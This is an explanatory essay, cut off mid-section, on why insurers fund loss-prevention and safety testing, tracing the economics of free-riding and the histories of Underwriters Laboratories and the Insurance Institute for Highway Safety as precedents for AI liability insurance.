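# Insurers as Funders of Safety Testing, from Underwriters Laboratories to AI Liability Insurance

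## Why an insurer would pay to prevent losses

Insurers pay for losses, but some also spend money to make losses rarer or smaller, which the trade calls loss prevention. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment. Property insurers later paid for standards and certificates for electrical equipment, and after the Second World War car insurers paid for ratings of how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, offers these cases as precedents for AI. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance against AI failures. He therefore has an interest in the comparison, though he finished the research before he joined.

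Most loss prevention serves the customer who pays for it. If an inspector finds a crack in a boiler and the owner repairs it, the insurer that sent the inspector avoids a claim. An insurer has less reason to fund a published safety test, because rival insurers and uninsured people can use the results without paying. Whether the companies that now insure AI would fund such tests, and which harms they would want tested first, depends on how insurers earn their money.

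### How insurance works

The buyer of an insurance policy, or policyholder, pays a premium, usually for one year of cover, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses up to a policy limit. The insurer can afford this because it makes the same promise to many people. If one house in a thousand burns down each year and costs $300,000 to rebuild, a thousand owners can cover the expected loss by paying $300 each, plus something for the insurer's running costs and profit. Each owner makes a small, certain payment to avoid the risk of a ruinous loss.

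An insurer's underwriters decide whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what conditions. If they charged everyone the average price, careful customers would leave for a rival that charged them less, which would raise the average cost of insuring those who stayed (Logue 2015, *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*). So underwriters ask questions, inspect premises, look at past claims and charge more where they see more risk. They also write exclusions, which are clauses that remove some kinds of loss from the policy, such as harm the policyholder causes on purpose.

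Pooling works badly when a single cause, such as a fire spreading through a whole district, leads to losses for many policyholders at once. Insurers hold capital in reserve against these correlated losses and buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, to share the largest ones. Because capital is expensive, an insurer gains from steadier claims as well as lower ones, so it has a reason to care about rare disasters that hardly change its average claims costs.

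First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a burnt house. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to other people, for instance when a manufacturer's product injures a customer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites estimates that liability insurers pay about 90 per cent of the money received by victims of torts (wrongs for which a court can award damages). A liability insurer owes money only if its policyholder does, so it can reduce what it pays either by preventing the injury or by helping the policyholder defeat the claim.

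Insurance may also make losses more common. An owner whose policy pays in full for a stolen car has less reason to lock it. Economists call this tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss "moral hazard", and higher policy limits leave more room for it. Insurers try to reduce it with deductibles, which leave the first part of each loss with the policyholder, and with premiums that rise after a claim. They may also refuse to insure anyone who skips a precaution.

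Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two American law professors, think that such tools can do more than repair the damage. Their 2012 paper, *Outsourcing Regulation*, points out that an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut premiums by more than the precaution costs the customer, and so win business. Once it has sold a policy, the insurer has a plainer motive, since it keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss that is prevented. That second motive is strong but short-lived. Most policies run for a year, as Logue noted in his later article, so an insurer can ignore much of the harm a careless customer will do after the policy ends, and it may never benefit from a precaution that takes five years to pay off.

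### A test that anyone can use

Some precautions help people other than the one who takes them. The Cato Institute's shorter version of Ben-Shahar and Logue's article gives the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so each transmitter also protects other cars nearby. Car owners cannot charge their neighbours for this protection, so they tend not to buy the device. An insurer with policies on many cars in the area gets part of that wider benefit, and insurers have often cut premiums by 20 per cent for owners who fit one. Trout makes the same point about fire. A fire-resistant house protects the houses beside it, so an insurer that covers most of the street has more to gain from fireproofing than any one owner.

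A published test result benefits even more people, because it is what economists call a public good. One person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else, and nobody can easily exclude those who did not pay. Suppose an insurer pays a laboratory to find out which heaters catch fire. Once the laboratory publishes the list, shoppers avoid the bad heaters, makers redesign them, and every fire insurer in the country pays fewer claims. The insurer could keep the list to itself and use it to set prices, but then makers and shoppers would learn little and most of the fires would still happen.

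So each insurer would like a rival to pay. This is free-riding, benefiting without contributing from something others pay for, and it can leave everybody without a test that would have been worth many times its cost. The classic account of the problem is the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson also explained how the problem can be overcome in what he called a privileged group, where at least one member would gain more from the good than its full cost. That member may pay for everything, even though the others benefit for free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that where no single member has so much at stake, a few together might pay, though each of them would then be tempted to free-ride on the others.

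An example with invented numbers shows how much an insurer must have at stake to pay for testing. Suppose the insurers in a market together pay $10 billion a year in claims, and a testing programme with a one-time cost of $30 million would cut those claims by 1 per cent, or $100 million a year. For the public, the programme would pay for itself in under four months. An insurer with a fifth of the market would save $20 million a year.

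The insurer keeps that saving only until premiums fall. Premiums reflect the claims that insurers expect, so when claims fall, competition eventually pushes premiums down to match, and the saving then goes to policyholders. If that happens after one year, the insurer has spent $30 million to save $20 million. If it takes two years, the insurer has saved $40 million and is $10 million ahead. A group with 80 per cent of the market comes out ahead in the first year, because it saves $80 million.

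| Who pays for the programme | Saving each year | Result if premiums fall after one year | Result if premiums fall after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insurer with 10% of the market | $10m | loses $20m | loses $10m |
| One insurer with 20% | $20m | loses $10m | gains $10m |
| A group with 80% | $80m | gains $50m | gains $130m |

In general, write *C* for the cost of the programme, *L* for the market's yearly claims, *r* for the fraction by which the programme cuts them and *T* for the number of years before premiums catch up. An insurer with share *s* of the market saves *s* × *r* × *L* in each of those years. It breaks even when its share is

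*s* = *C* / (*r* × *L* × *T*).

Here that gives 30 per cent when *T* is one year and 15 per cent when it is two. (The formula ignores interest, which would raise the share a little.)

The time *T* is probably the hardest of the four to know, and it depends partly on the free riders. A rival of the same size that paid nothing also saves $20 million a year but has no $30 million to recover, so it can afford to cut its prices first. The more fiercely insurers compete on price, the sooner the saving reaches their customers. That benefits the customers but makes it less likely that anyone will pay for the next programme.

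The 80 per cent group would not hold together by itself either. Suppose it consists of four insurers with a fifth of the market each, premiums fall after a year, and the four split the bill at $7.5 million each. Any one of them would do better to leave, because the other three would carry on, paying $10 million each and still saving $20 million each. If a second member left, the last two would pay $15 million each and still be ahead. Neither of those two would leave, because doing so would end the programme and lose them $20 million in savings to avoid a $15 million payment. On these figures, the market could end up with a test funded by insurers with 40 per cent of the market, or with no test if all four wait for others to pay.

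### Do insurers make the world safer?

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that private insurers can replace or add to some of the safety work of governments, and in places do it better. Government inspectors see only a small sample of what an industry does, and their pay doesn't depend on results. Courts consider only the evidence the two parties choose to present. An insurer has to collect information about risk to set its prices, and it loses money when it gets the risk wrong. It can also be more flexible. An agency must decide whether everyone has to install sprinklers, whereas an insurer can offer a discount that matches the reduction in risk and let each owner decide whether sprinklers are worth installing.

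Ben-Shahar and Logue do not expect every insurer to work to prevent losses. A health insurer that pays for injuries from a dangerous product seldom knows which products its customers buy. The manufacturer's liability insurer asks how the firm designs, builds and inspects the product, because it may have to pay for each defect. Ben-Shahar and Logue see this as a reason to make manufacturers strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness), since the law then puts the cost on the insurer best able to reduce the risk. They also cite some direct evidence that workplace safety improved, mostly at larger firms, where insurers tied the price of workers' compensation cover to each employer's injury record.

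Logue has since been more cautious. In 2015 he set out the case, called it "the most optimistic version" of the story, and listed the obstacles. An insurer can raise the price or withdraw cover but cannot compel anyone, and many insurers hardly adjust their prices to a customer's behaviour because monitoring it costs too much. American law also discourages insurers from inspecting workplaces, because an insurer that does so takes on a duty to inspect with reasonable care, and people it fails to protect may be able to sue. Some officials at large insurers told Logue that this made them reluctant to get too involved in their customers' safety decisions. He could not check the claim against data, which insurers rarely share.

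Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, made the best-known reply in 2022. They call the hopeful view the "regulation thesis" and object that insurers' safety work should be judged against what would happen without insurance. Suppose, to invent figures again, that a thousand uninsured firms would have 50 accidents a year, that full cover makes them careless enough to have 60, and that the insurer's inspections bring the number down to 55. The inspections prevent five accidents a year, but there are still five more than if nobody had bought insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz think most of insurers' safety work only reduces the extra risk that insurance itself creates, and that insurers rarely push risk below the level without insurance.

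To show that insurance reduced accidents, we need to estimate how many would have happened without it. Industry-wide safety records don't provide that estimate. Trout notes that injury rates for American workers fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers pay for injuries and insurers had sent in safety engineers. But machinery also changed in those years, and the new liability would have given employers a reason to prevent injuries even without insurers.

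Trout replies to Abraham and Schwarcz that firms without insurance often take too little care already. His main example is a firm that cannot pay for the harm it might do, which lawyers call judgment-proof. A company with $10 million in assets that could cause a billion-dollar disaster has at most $10 million to lose, and takes care accordingly. If it must buy a large liability policy, the insurer will charge an annual premium based on the expected harm the policy covers, and will charge less if the danger shrinks. The firm then bears a cost that it used to leave to its victims. It would never buy such a policy voluntarily, because it could escape the same debts through bankruptcy. The argument therefore supports compulsory insurance much better than insurance in general. Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including one on drilling companies, in which firms with little to lose took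 less care and an insurance requirement helped.

His other example is closer to testing. When safety research would benefit all the rival manufacturers in a market, each holds back from funding it, for the same reason that insurers do in the heater example. An insurer that covers several of the rivals wants fewer accidents from all of them, whichever one wins the market. It can pay for research that none of its customers would fund alone, if its share of the insurance market is large enough to make this worthwhile.

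### Could insurers gain from more risk?

In *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat of Tel Aviv University argue that insurers will probably do too little to prevent losses. They reason that an insurer gains less from effective prevention because rival insurers learn how to do it too, and customers may become so safe that they no longer need much insurance.

The leak to rivals is the free-riding in the worked example, and a large enough share of the market solves it. A large share does not stop the leak to customers, since a dominant insurer has the most business to lose. How much this matters depends on the profit margin. If insurers in the example earn five cents for every dollar of claims, the fall in premiums lowers the whole market's profit by $5 million a year. An insurer with a fifth of the market loses $1 million of that. In the case where that insurer came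 out $10 million ahead, ten years of lost profit would wipe out the gain. However, Ben-Shahar and Logue expect cheaper cover to bring in new customers, and in the example about 1 per cent more customers would make up the loss. That is plausible for cover that many firms go without because of the price, but less so for car insurance, which most American states already require of every driver.

In any given year, each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer accidents. But insurers as a group depend on risk for their business, and Avraham and Porat think that if insurers could choose the amount of risk in society, they would set it somewhat too high. Avraham and Porat accept, however, that insurers do try to prevent extreme correlated losses, which could bankrupt them.

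Insurers would have to act together to influence the level of risk, and Avraham and Porat believe they can, through lobbying and their influence on state regulators. The Supreme Court brought insurers under federal competition law in 1944, but Congress then passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempts much of their business from that law. As an example of insurers using this power, Avraham and Porat cite self-driving cars, which they say insurers have tried to delay. Forecasters expect such cars to cut fatal accidents by 90 per cent and to shrink the industry's largest line of business by some 60 per cent by 2050.

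Others dispute the charge, which is the harshest version of the case against regulation by insurance. They include Abraham and Schwarcz, who are themselves sceptics of such regulation. Trout's own reply is that most of what insurers do already aims at reducing risk. An insurer can also profit directly when total losses fall in a way it foresaw and planned for. The two sides also disagree about the history of car safety. Ben-Shahar and Logue count the insurers' lobbying for compulsory airbags as a success, while Avraham and Porat list passive restraints, the class of devices that includes airbags, among the improvements that insurers resisted.

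A group of insurers with 80 per cent of the market makes the testing programme profitable within a year, but insurers would also need such a group to keep risk high. Trout cites the McCarran-Ferguson Act in favour of such a group, because the Act would let AI companies set up a shared insurer without much fear of competition law. Whether a group uses its power to reduce risk or to keep it high probably depends on whether it fears losses more than it values the business those losses bring.

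A more ordinary worry is that insurers can save money by shifting losses to someone else instead of reducing them, a distinction Avraham and Porat draw. In one of their examples, a driver with a dashboard camera can produce the film when the other driver was at fault and discard it when it is unhelpful, so the driver's insurer pays less while the roads get no safer. They also describe American laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. After such laws passed, hospital payments to injured patients fell by 60 per cent, partly because patients who had heard an apology settled for less, but this did not make operations safer. A liability insurer can reduce what it pays out through either legal defence or safety testing, so the two compete for its money.

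### The conditions under which it works

Few people in this debate now claim that insurers always or never make their customers safer. In a 2025 article, Trout tries to work out when they do by looking at the type of customer, the type of risk, the type of insurer, and the number of insurers in the market. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but AIUC did not fund the article. Two research organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did.

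Trout finds that insurers work hardest to prevent losses at large firms. It costs about as much to study one big factory as one small shop, and the factory's premium can pay for the study. Insurance insiders told him that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get far more attention than the rest. Insurers do little for ordinary consumers, with exceptions such as devices that monitor driving. In one American study, drivers who volunteered for monitoring were safer than average to begin with and became 30 per cent safer.

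The type of risk matters more. Trout finds that insurers work hardest to prevent catastrophes, because they cannot wait for claims to accumulate and then adjust their prices. Studies of pollution insurance fit this. Insured firms seem to do better on large disasters, such as leaks from storage tanks, but worse or only slightly better on small, frequent spills. However, when a catastrophe is also new, insurers usually leave the market, as they did with terrorism after September 2001, and then have no reason to pay for prevention. Fast-changing technology makes it hard to know which precautions will still be worth having in a few years. Harm that surfaces decades later, as with asbestos, breaks the link between a firm's conduct and its premium. Criminals adapt to whatever precaution an insurer recommends. Trout adds that when liability is clearer and stricter, insurers can save less through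 lawyers and have to save more through safety.

Trout favours specialist insurers and mutuals. A mutual is owned by its policyholders, so the money it saves through prevention goes back to the people who took the precautions. Avraham and Porat worry that an insurer's savings from prevention will pass to its customers, but they too regard mutuals as an exception. Trout writes that nearly all the prominent successes of insurers as regulators involve a mutual. He expects little from a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, because it has no independence from that firm and no other customers whose losses it could reduce.

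To win customers, competing insurers may look for better precautions, but they may also be tempted to sell cover too cheaply in a new market before they understand the danger. When a few insurers hold most of the market, less of the benefit of their research goes to rivals, as in the worked example. Trout concludes that a single specialised insurer that covers a whole industry against catastrophe, preferably a mutual, would have the strongest effect. He does not expect such a company to appear without government intervention, and he proposes one for the leading AI developers.

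## Underwriters Laboratories: fire insurers found a testing laboratory

American fire insurers shared the cost of fire protection before any of them paid for a laboratory. In 1886, an association of Cincinnati insurers set up a salvage corps, modeled on a fire patrol in Chicago, to protect buildings and goods during fires. While the city's firemen rescued people and fought the flames, the corps spread heavy cotton covers over stock and furniture, shut off sprinklers and cleared smoke. It protected both insured and uninsured property for free.

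The insurers probably did this because a fire in an uninsured shop could spread to the insured shop next door, and because a crew at a burning building had little time to check who held a policy. The insurers in the association shared the cost, and uninsured owners paid nothing. The corps lasted until 1959, when the city's fire department took over the work.

A salvage corps can limit a loss only after a fire has started. By the 1890s insurers also faced a new cause of fire, electrical wiring, which few people understood.

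### An inspector at the Chicago fair

William Merrill, who had studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, inspected wiring for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers. He urged the Board to have electrical equipment tested before it went on sale, but the Board turned him down. This account comes from *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, which Merrill later founded. The book relies in places on the work of the historian Scott Knowles.

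The World's Columbian Exposition, held in Chicago in 1893, gave Merrill his chance. The builders had run miles of untried wiring through halls faced with jute and plaster, and in 1892 the insurers considered refusing to cover the buildings. Two local insurers' organisations asked for help from their colleagues in Boston, who sent Merrill. He walked the site with the fire patrols and checked the wiring, exhibits and alarms, and the insurers then wrote the policies, partly because of his inspections. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, a page by the charity that now heads the group, the fair ran without a major electrical fire. There were smaller ones, and twelve firemen died in a fire at the Cold Storage Building.

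Some makers of electrical equipment then asked Merrill how to confirm that their products were safe. In 1894 he opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau in a room above a Chicago fire patrol station. Two insurers' associations, the Chicago Underwriters Association and the Western Insurance Union, funded it, according to *About Us*, a page by ULSE, the group's present standards body. Merrill's measuring devices and furniture cost $350, according to the encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began to contribute. In 1895 Merrill and his assistants ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test.

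The insurers behind the bureau were stock companies, owned by shareholders rather than policyholders, so the bureau is an exception to Trout's observation that nearly all the prominent successes of insurers as regulators involve a mutual. An association spread the cost among companies that competed for customers.

In the early 1900s Merrill incorporated the bureau as Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and insurers and manufacturers came to share its costs. *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011) reprints part of a 1912 speech in which George Babb, the National Board's president, described the arrangement. The Board had paid for the buildings and equipment and took no rent or dividends. Manufacturers paid the running costs of testing their own products, as closely as the laboratory could calculate them.

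Merrill later put the insurers' contribution at a quarter of a million dollars, which was very little compared with what they stood to lose. Fires cost the United States about $350 million in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, according to UL (2019). Insurers bore only part of that. If they bore half, the laboratory would have repaid their whole contribution by cutting claims by about one part in 700 for a single year. By the break-even formula given earlier, if it cut claims by 1 per cent, an insurer with 14 per cent of the market could have made the whole contribution alone and recovered its money within a year.

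It is harder to establish whether the laboratory cut claims by that much. Fire losses reached a record $521 million in 1922, but prices had nearly doubled since 1906 and the country had many more buildings, so the rise is weak evidence against the laboratory. The totals also don't show what losses would have been without it.

### From a test to a label

Buyers could not judge fire equipment by looking at it. When fire broke out in Chicago's Iroquois Theater in 1903 and killed 602 people, the extinguishers on hand were tubes that held a few cents' worth of baking soda. UL responded by writing down what each type of product must withstand and testing products against that standard. Its first standard, in 1903, covered tin-clad fire doors. By the early 1920s, the first volume of its standards ran to more than 500 pages.

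Writing a good standard took research. To test roofing, engineers directed flames from 36 burners at a mock roof and dropped red-hot discs on it. Engineers also found that an ordinary wall finish of plaster on wooden strips lasted about five minutes in a fully developed fire, and the usual cheap substitute less than two. In 1920 UL's curve of furnace temperature against time became a national standard. Because laboratories now exposed every sample to the same fire, they could rate almost any wall, floor or column by how long it lasted. The curve was a public good that any insurer or builder could use.

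A manufacturer who wanted UL's approval filed a description of the product and sent as many samples as the laboratory asked for. The tests took between ten days and six months, and averaged one month in 1916. Engineers burned, corroded, weathered and dropped the samples, and one of them described the approach as "we give it hell". About half the products passed. The manufacturer paid whether or not the product passed. Manufacturers whose products failed could read the standard, change the design and apply again, but UL took pride in not acting as their consulting engineer.

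The engineers' report then went to a council of outside experts. Many of them were insurance underwriters, and none had a personal or business interest in the result. In 1914 the council had 22 members, including the director of the federal Bureau of Standards. If the council approved the report, UL notified its branches and the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins. The listing began this way, as a published record that a product of a certain design has met the standard.

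Merrill did not think a listing was enough, because a manufacturer could submit a well-made sample and then sell inferior goods. In a 1914 speech, reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), he called it a fallacy to judge a manufacturer's whole output by tests on a sample. UL had started a label service in 1906 to address this problem. Its inspectors visited factories, daily where necessary, tested goods coming off the line and put UL labels on those that matched the approved sample. By 1914 they were working in about 1,000 factories, the laboratory did 60 per cent of its work outside its own building, and manufacturers used 40 million labels a year. In some industries UL also collected labelled goods after months or years of use and tested them again.

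None of this obliged anyone to apply, but there was pressure from insurers and city electrical inspectors, who could accept a labeled product without testing it themselves. In 1914 UL signed an agreement with the National Board and the National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire codes. Under the agreement, UL alone decided whether a device was technically suitable, and the association used UL's test results in its codes. Once a city adopted such a code, a product without UL's approval could be hard to sell there.

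Merrill also argued that the label protected manufacturers from rivals who undercut them with worse goods, so that price competition no longer forced everyone's quality down. But makers of rubber-covered electrical wire disputed the laboratory's standard for five years before they backed it as a group.

Legislators still apply this pressure. Batteries in electric bikes and scooters can catch fire, and in 2025 Georgia added UL's standards for these vehicles to its fire safety rules, while Illinois passed a law based on them. ULSE's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes how the standards body worked on these measures with officials in both states, who in Georgia came from the office of the insurance and fire safety commissioner.

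### Manufacturers take over the bill

UL separated its finances from the National Board's in 1917 and then supported itself by charging manufacturers. Both sides had reasons to want the split. In December 1911 the fire hose maker Gutta Percha and Rubber Manufacturing Company had sued the National Board, alleging that it was a monopoly in restraint of trade. Babb told the Board's members that it had never been in litigation before. A fuse manufacturer also sued UL. The Online Books Page's *More about Underwriters' Laboratories* lists a 1916 report on that case, in which the Bureau of Standards compared the company's refillable fuses with approved ones. C. F. Shallcross of the National Board wrote to Merrill about the need to keep the Board out of such disputes.

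A group of insurers large enough to solve the free-rider problem can also attract antitrust lawsuits, because failing a test hurts a manufacturer most when nearly all insurers accept the result. In 1912 insurers did not yet have the protection of the McCarran-Ferguson Act.

Merrill wanted distance from the insurers too, because some outsiders thought UL served the National Board's agenda. He defended the insurers' record, writing that he knew of no other business that had given so much to a public cause. But he objected to the Board's press notices about its "large annual contributions", a claim he said the published accounts would not support.

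Fees dealt with the free-rider problem in a different way. A manufacturer who didn't pay got no label, so rivals could not share the benefit for free. Insurers still got safer products without paying for the tests. Their money had been needed mainly to build the laboratory and establish its reputation. After that, manufacturers valued the label enough to cover the cost of testing. Research such as the work on the temperature curve still benefited everyone, whether or not they paid, and after 1917 UL had to fund it from fees.

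UL's income now came from the firms whose products it judged, which threatened its independence. Several things limited the danger. Manufacturers paid even if their products failed, so UL did not lose the fee by refusing one. The label was worth paying for only as long as insurers and inspectors trusted it, which gave UL a reason to protect its reputation. Insurers also kept a say in how UL was run. A. G. Dugan, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, chaired its board from 1921 to 1938. An introduction to Popular Electronics' *Behind the U.L. Label* (1955) still describes UL as a nonprofit that the National Board sponsored, and warns that the label covers fire safety and does not guarantee that a device works.

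### The Federal Pacific circuit breakers

A circuit breaker cuts off the current when a circuit carries more than it safely can. Federal Pacific Electric sold UL-listed Stab-Lok breakers for use in American homes. In 1979 Reliance Electric, an Exxon subsidiary, acquired Federal Pacific. The next year Reliance told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household products, that many of the breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements. According to CPSC (1983), the agency's own testing confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's calibration tests. These tests check that a breaker carries its rated current and trips within a set time when the current rises above it.

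Reliance sued the previous owner's successor, so it had an interest in blaming Federal Pacific's old management. In a securities filing, reproduced by the building-inspection website InspectAPedia as *FPE Fraud SEC Report*, it contended that Federal Pacific's listings rested on years of "improper and deceptive practices". A New Jersey court later held that the company had broken the state's consumer fraud law by cheating in tests to gain UL's approval, according to the American Society of Home Inspectors' article *New Jersey finds Federal Pacific (FPE) Guilty of Consumer Fraud* (2005).

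The best defence of UL is that, on this evidence, it was the victim of a fraud. It changed its test procedures and eventually withdrew the listing, and some of the products stayed off its lists for several years. But UL's system was meant to catch manufacturers whose goods did not match their samples, and the fraud went on under it for a long time. InspectAPedia's *Exxon Buys A Federal Pacific Electric Stab-Lok® Panel Scandal* reports a suggestion from a CPSC employee who had once worked at UL that Federal Pacific had rigged equipment at its own test site to fool UL's visiting inspectors. This is one person's suggestion, and the details of UL's dealings with the company were confidential. If the suggestion is right, the weak point was that UL's inspectors relied on equipment that the manufacturer controlled.

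It is less clear whether the breakers endangered anyone. Reliance argued that they would trip at most overloads, and that where they might not, the current was too low to overheat household wiring. The CPSC had too little data to accept or reject this. It estimated that finding out would cost several million dollars, out of an annual budget of $34 million, and closed the case in 1983. In 2011 it added a note to its announcement to clarify that it had reached no conclusion about the breakers' safety. Home insurers would pay for any resulting fires, so several million dollars would have been a modest sum for them as a group, but a large one for any insurer acting alone.

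### The three UL organisations and their work on AI

Start-ups that now insure AI cite UL's early laboratory as their model. UL's successors also work on AI, but they are very different from that laboratory, which was a room above a fire station.

The audited accounts in Underwriters Laboratories' *Reports on Federal Awards in Accordance with the Uniform Guidance* describe UL's three organisations as they stood at the end of 2025. The parent is a charity, UL Research Institutes, which carries out and publishes safety research. It controls UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), a nonprofit that writes standards. ULSE owns 62 per cent of UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products for fees. UL Solutions has traded on the New York Stock Exchange since April 2024, but ULSE's shares carry extra votes, which give it about 94 per cent of the voting power. UL Solutions reported in its annual results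 that its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in 2025.

In November 2025 UL Solutions began to offer safety certification for products that use AI (UL Solutions, 2025). The requirements, set out in UL 3115, cover areas such as robustness, privacy, fairness, security and human oversight. UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", a set of criteria that UL Solutions writes for technology that does not yet have a UL standard. A product that meets the criteria may carry a UL mark. An outline is quicker to update than a standard, which helps because AI changes fast.

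The company's announcement promised "testing and assessments". Six months later its chief scientist, Robert Slone, said in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that it was delivering the service "entirely through document review". Customers send in documents showing how they built their systems, and UL Solutions does no physical testing. In the same interview Slone said that the company tests how a system responds under different conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a review of documents. He said that a certificate applies to one version of a product, for one use, at one point in time, and does not mean that the product is free of risk.

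Merrill thought that testing a sample was not enough. UL Solutions now certifies AI products without testing a sample itself, though it plans to monitor and recertify them as they change, which is closer to the old factory visits. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* also advertises training, advice on managing AI, and verification of customers' marketing claims. A company that sells both advice and certificates has to keep the two separate. The early laboratory avoided this problem by refusing to advise manufacturers whose products had failed.

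ULSE focuses mainly on subjects other than AI. It issued or revised 278 standards in 2025, and its annual report gives most prominence to lithium-ion batteries and carbon monoxide. AI was among the topics at a set of four workshops it held in China with UL Solutions. In a tax return, ULSE listed expenses of $38.3 million and revenue of $28.7 million for its standards programme, so it had to cover almost $10 million from other sources.

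The Digital Safety Research Institute carries out the charity's research on AI testing. According to UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety*, the institute's staff develop methods for checking whether chatbots answer correctly and safely, and tools for spotting images and other media that AI has generated or altered. They are also working on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The institute publishes its tools as open source so other evaluators can use and adapt them, and it runs research competitions. Kevin Dixon became its head in November 2026, according to UL Research Institutes' *Newsroom*.

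The UL group could afford much more work of this kind. ULSE received $2.1 billion from selling shares in UL Solutions in 2024 and another $1.1 billion in 2025, and the group held $6.55 billion in investments at the end of 2025. Spending 4 per cent of those investments each year would provide about $260 million annually, without fees from manufacturers or contributions from insurers.

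## The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety: car insurers pay for crash tests

By 1917, manufacturers' fees funded Underwriters Laboratories. American car insurers, by contrast, still pay the whole cost of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which three associations of insurers founded in 1959. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, the associations represented more than 500 companies and 80 per cent of the car insurance market. In the earlier worked example, a group with that market share recovered the cost of a testing programme within a year.

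For its first ten years IIHS mostly passed insurers' money to universities and other bodies that worked on road safety, a field that then concentrated on preventing crashes. This changed in 1969, when the board voted to make IIHS a research organisation and William Haddon became its president. Haddon, a physician who had been the federal government's first highway safety chief, reasoned that some crashes will happen whatever drivers do, so researchers should also study what happens to people during and after a crash. For example, a steering column that collapses instead of piercing the driver's chest saves lives when a crash does happen.

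The change suited insurers because they can do little about how a customer drives between renewals, whereas a safer design protects everyone who buys that model, including careless drivers. Under Haddon, IIHS ran rear-impact crash tests in which fuel tanks ruptured and caught fire, and the government responded with new rules.

In 1972 insurers added the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which pools their claims records. A single insurer may have too few claims on one model to tell whether high losses are due to the car or to chance. HLDI now collects records from companies with about 85 per cent of the market and publishes losses by make and model under six types of cover. An early finding was that small cars had higher collision losses than large ones, although many people had expected small cars to avoid crashes more easily. Later it found that cars with electronic stability control,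 which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, had collision losses 15 to 17 per cent lower. More manufacturers then fitted the system, and the federal government eventually required it.

### What the institute costs

In 2023 IIHS had revenue of $36.3 million and spent $34.1 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Insurance Institute For Highway Safety*. HLDI spent another $4.5 million, but IIHS funds HLDI's budget, so most of that is probably already in the IIHS total (Siviq's *Highway Loss Data Institute* reproduces the filing). Americans paid $316.7 billion in premiums for private car insurance that year, according to Agency Checklists (2024). The institute therefore cost about one cent for every $100 of premium, or about 16 cents for a driver who paid $1,500.

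Each member pays in proportion to its liability premiums, so larger insurers pay more, but they can save more on claims. More than 100 companies belong, and they write 94 per cent of private car liability premiums, according to IIHS's *Membership*. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the board includes executives from Chubb, Progressive and Erie.

An insurer with a large market share could have afforded the institute's whole budget. Progressive wrote $48.3 billion of premiums in 2023, about 15 per cent of the market, according to Autobody News' *Top U.S. Auto Insurers Expand Market Share in 2024, Led by Progressive*. If Progressive spent two-thirds of that on claims, cutting them by slightly more than 0.1 per cent for one year would have recovered the $34.1 million budget. The five largest insurers, all of which are members, held 62 per cent of the market. Without the other members, they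 could have funded the institute for less than two cents per $100 of premium.

IIHS gives insurers reasons to join beyond the common good. The crash ratings are free to everyone, but members also get detailed loss data from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), software that identifies a car's model and features from its serial number, and publicity material with their own logos. Mancur Olson called rewards that only contributors receive selective incentives. New members pay 20% of the full rate in their first year and reach the full rate in their fifth year. IIHS's strategic plan for 2025 to 2029 makes keeping existing members the main aim of its work with the industry, ahead of recruiting new ones.

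The institute's members cover nearly the whole market, which also addresses the problem Logue raised about one-year policies. A crash rating affects cars that people will buy over the next few years and may drive for a decade or more. Many owners will change insurers in that time, but the new insurer will probably be a member too.

UL charges manufacturers for testing, but that would not work for crash ratings. IIHS publishes a rating whether or not the manufacturer wants it, and a company whose car did badly would rather pay to keep the result private. Insurers therefore have to keep paying, but IIHS does not depend on income from the companies whose cars it rates.

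### The small overlap test

In 1995 IIHS began publishing crash ratings based on a test in which 40 per cent of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. About half the vehicles did badly at first, but virtually all have earned the top rating since the 2013 model year. Drivers of top-rated cars still died in frontal crashes. IIHS researchers found that in about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured these drivers, only the front corner of the car had struck something, such as a tree or another car.

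Strong metal rails in the front of a car absorb much of the energy of a crash. A blow to the corner often misses them, so the passenger compartment has to absorb most of the force. The federal government's frontal test could not reveal this weakness because the car hits a barrier across its full width, at 35 miles per hour, according to Work Truck's report on the new test.

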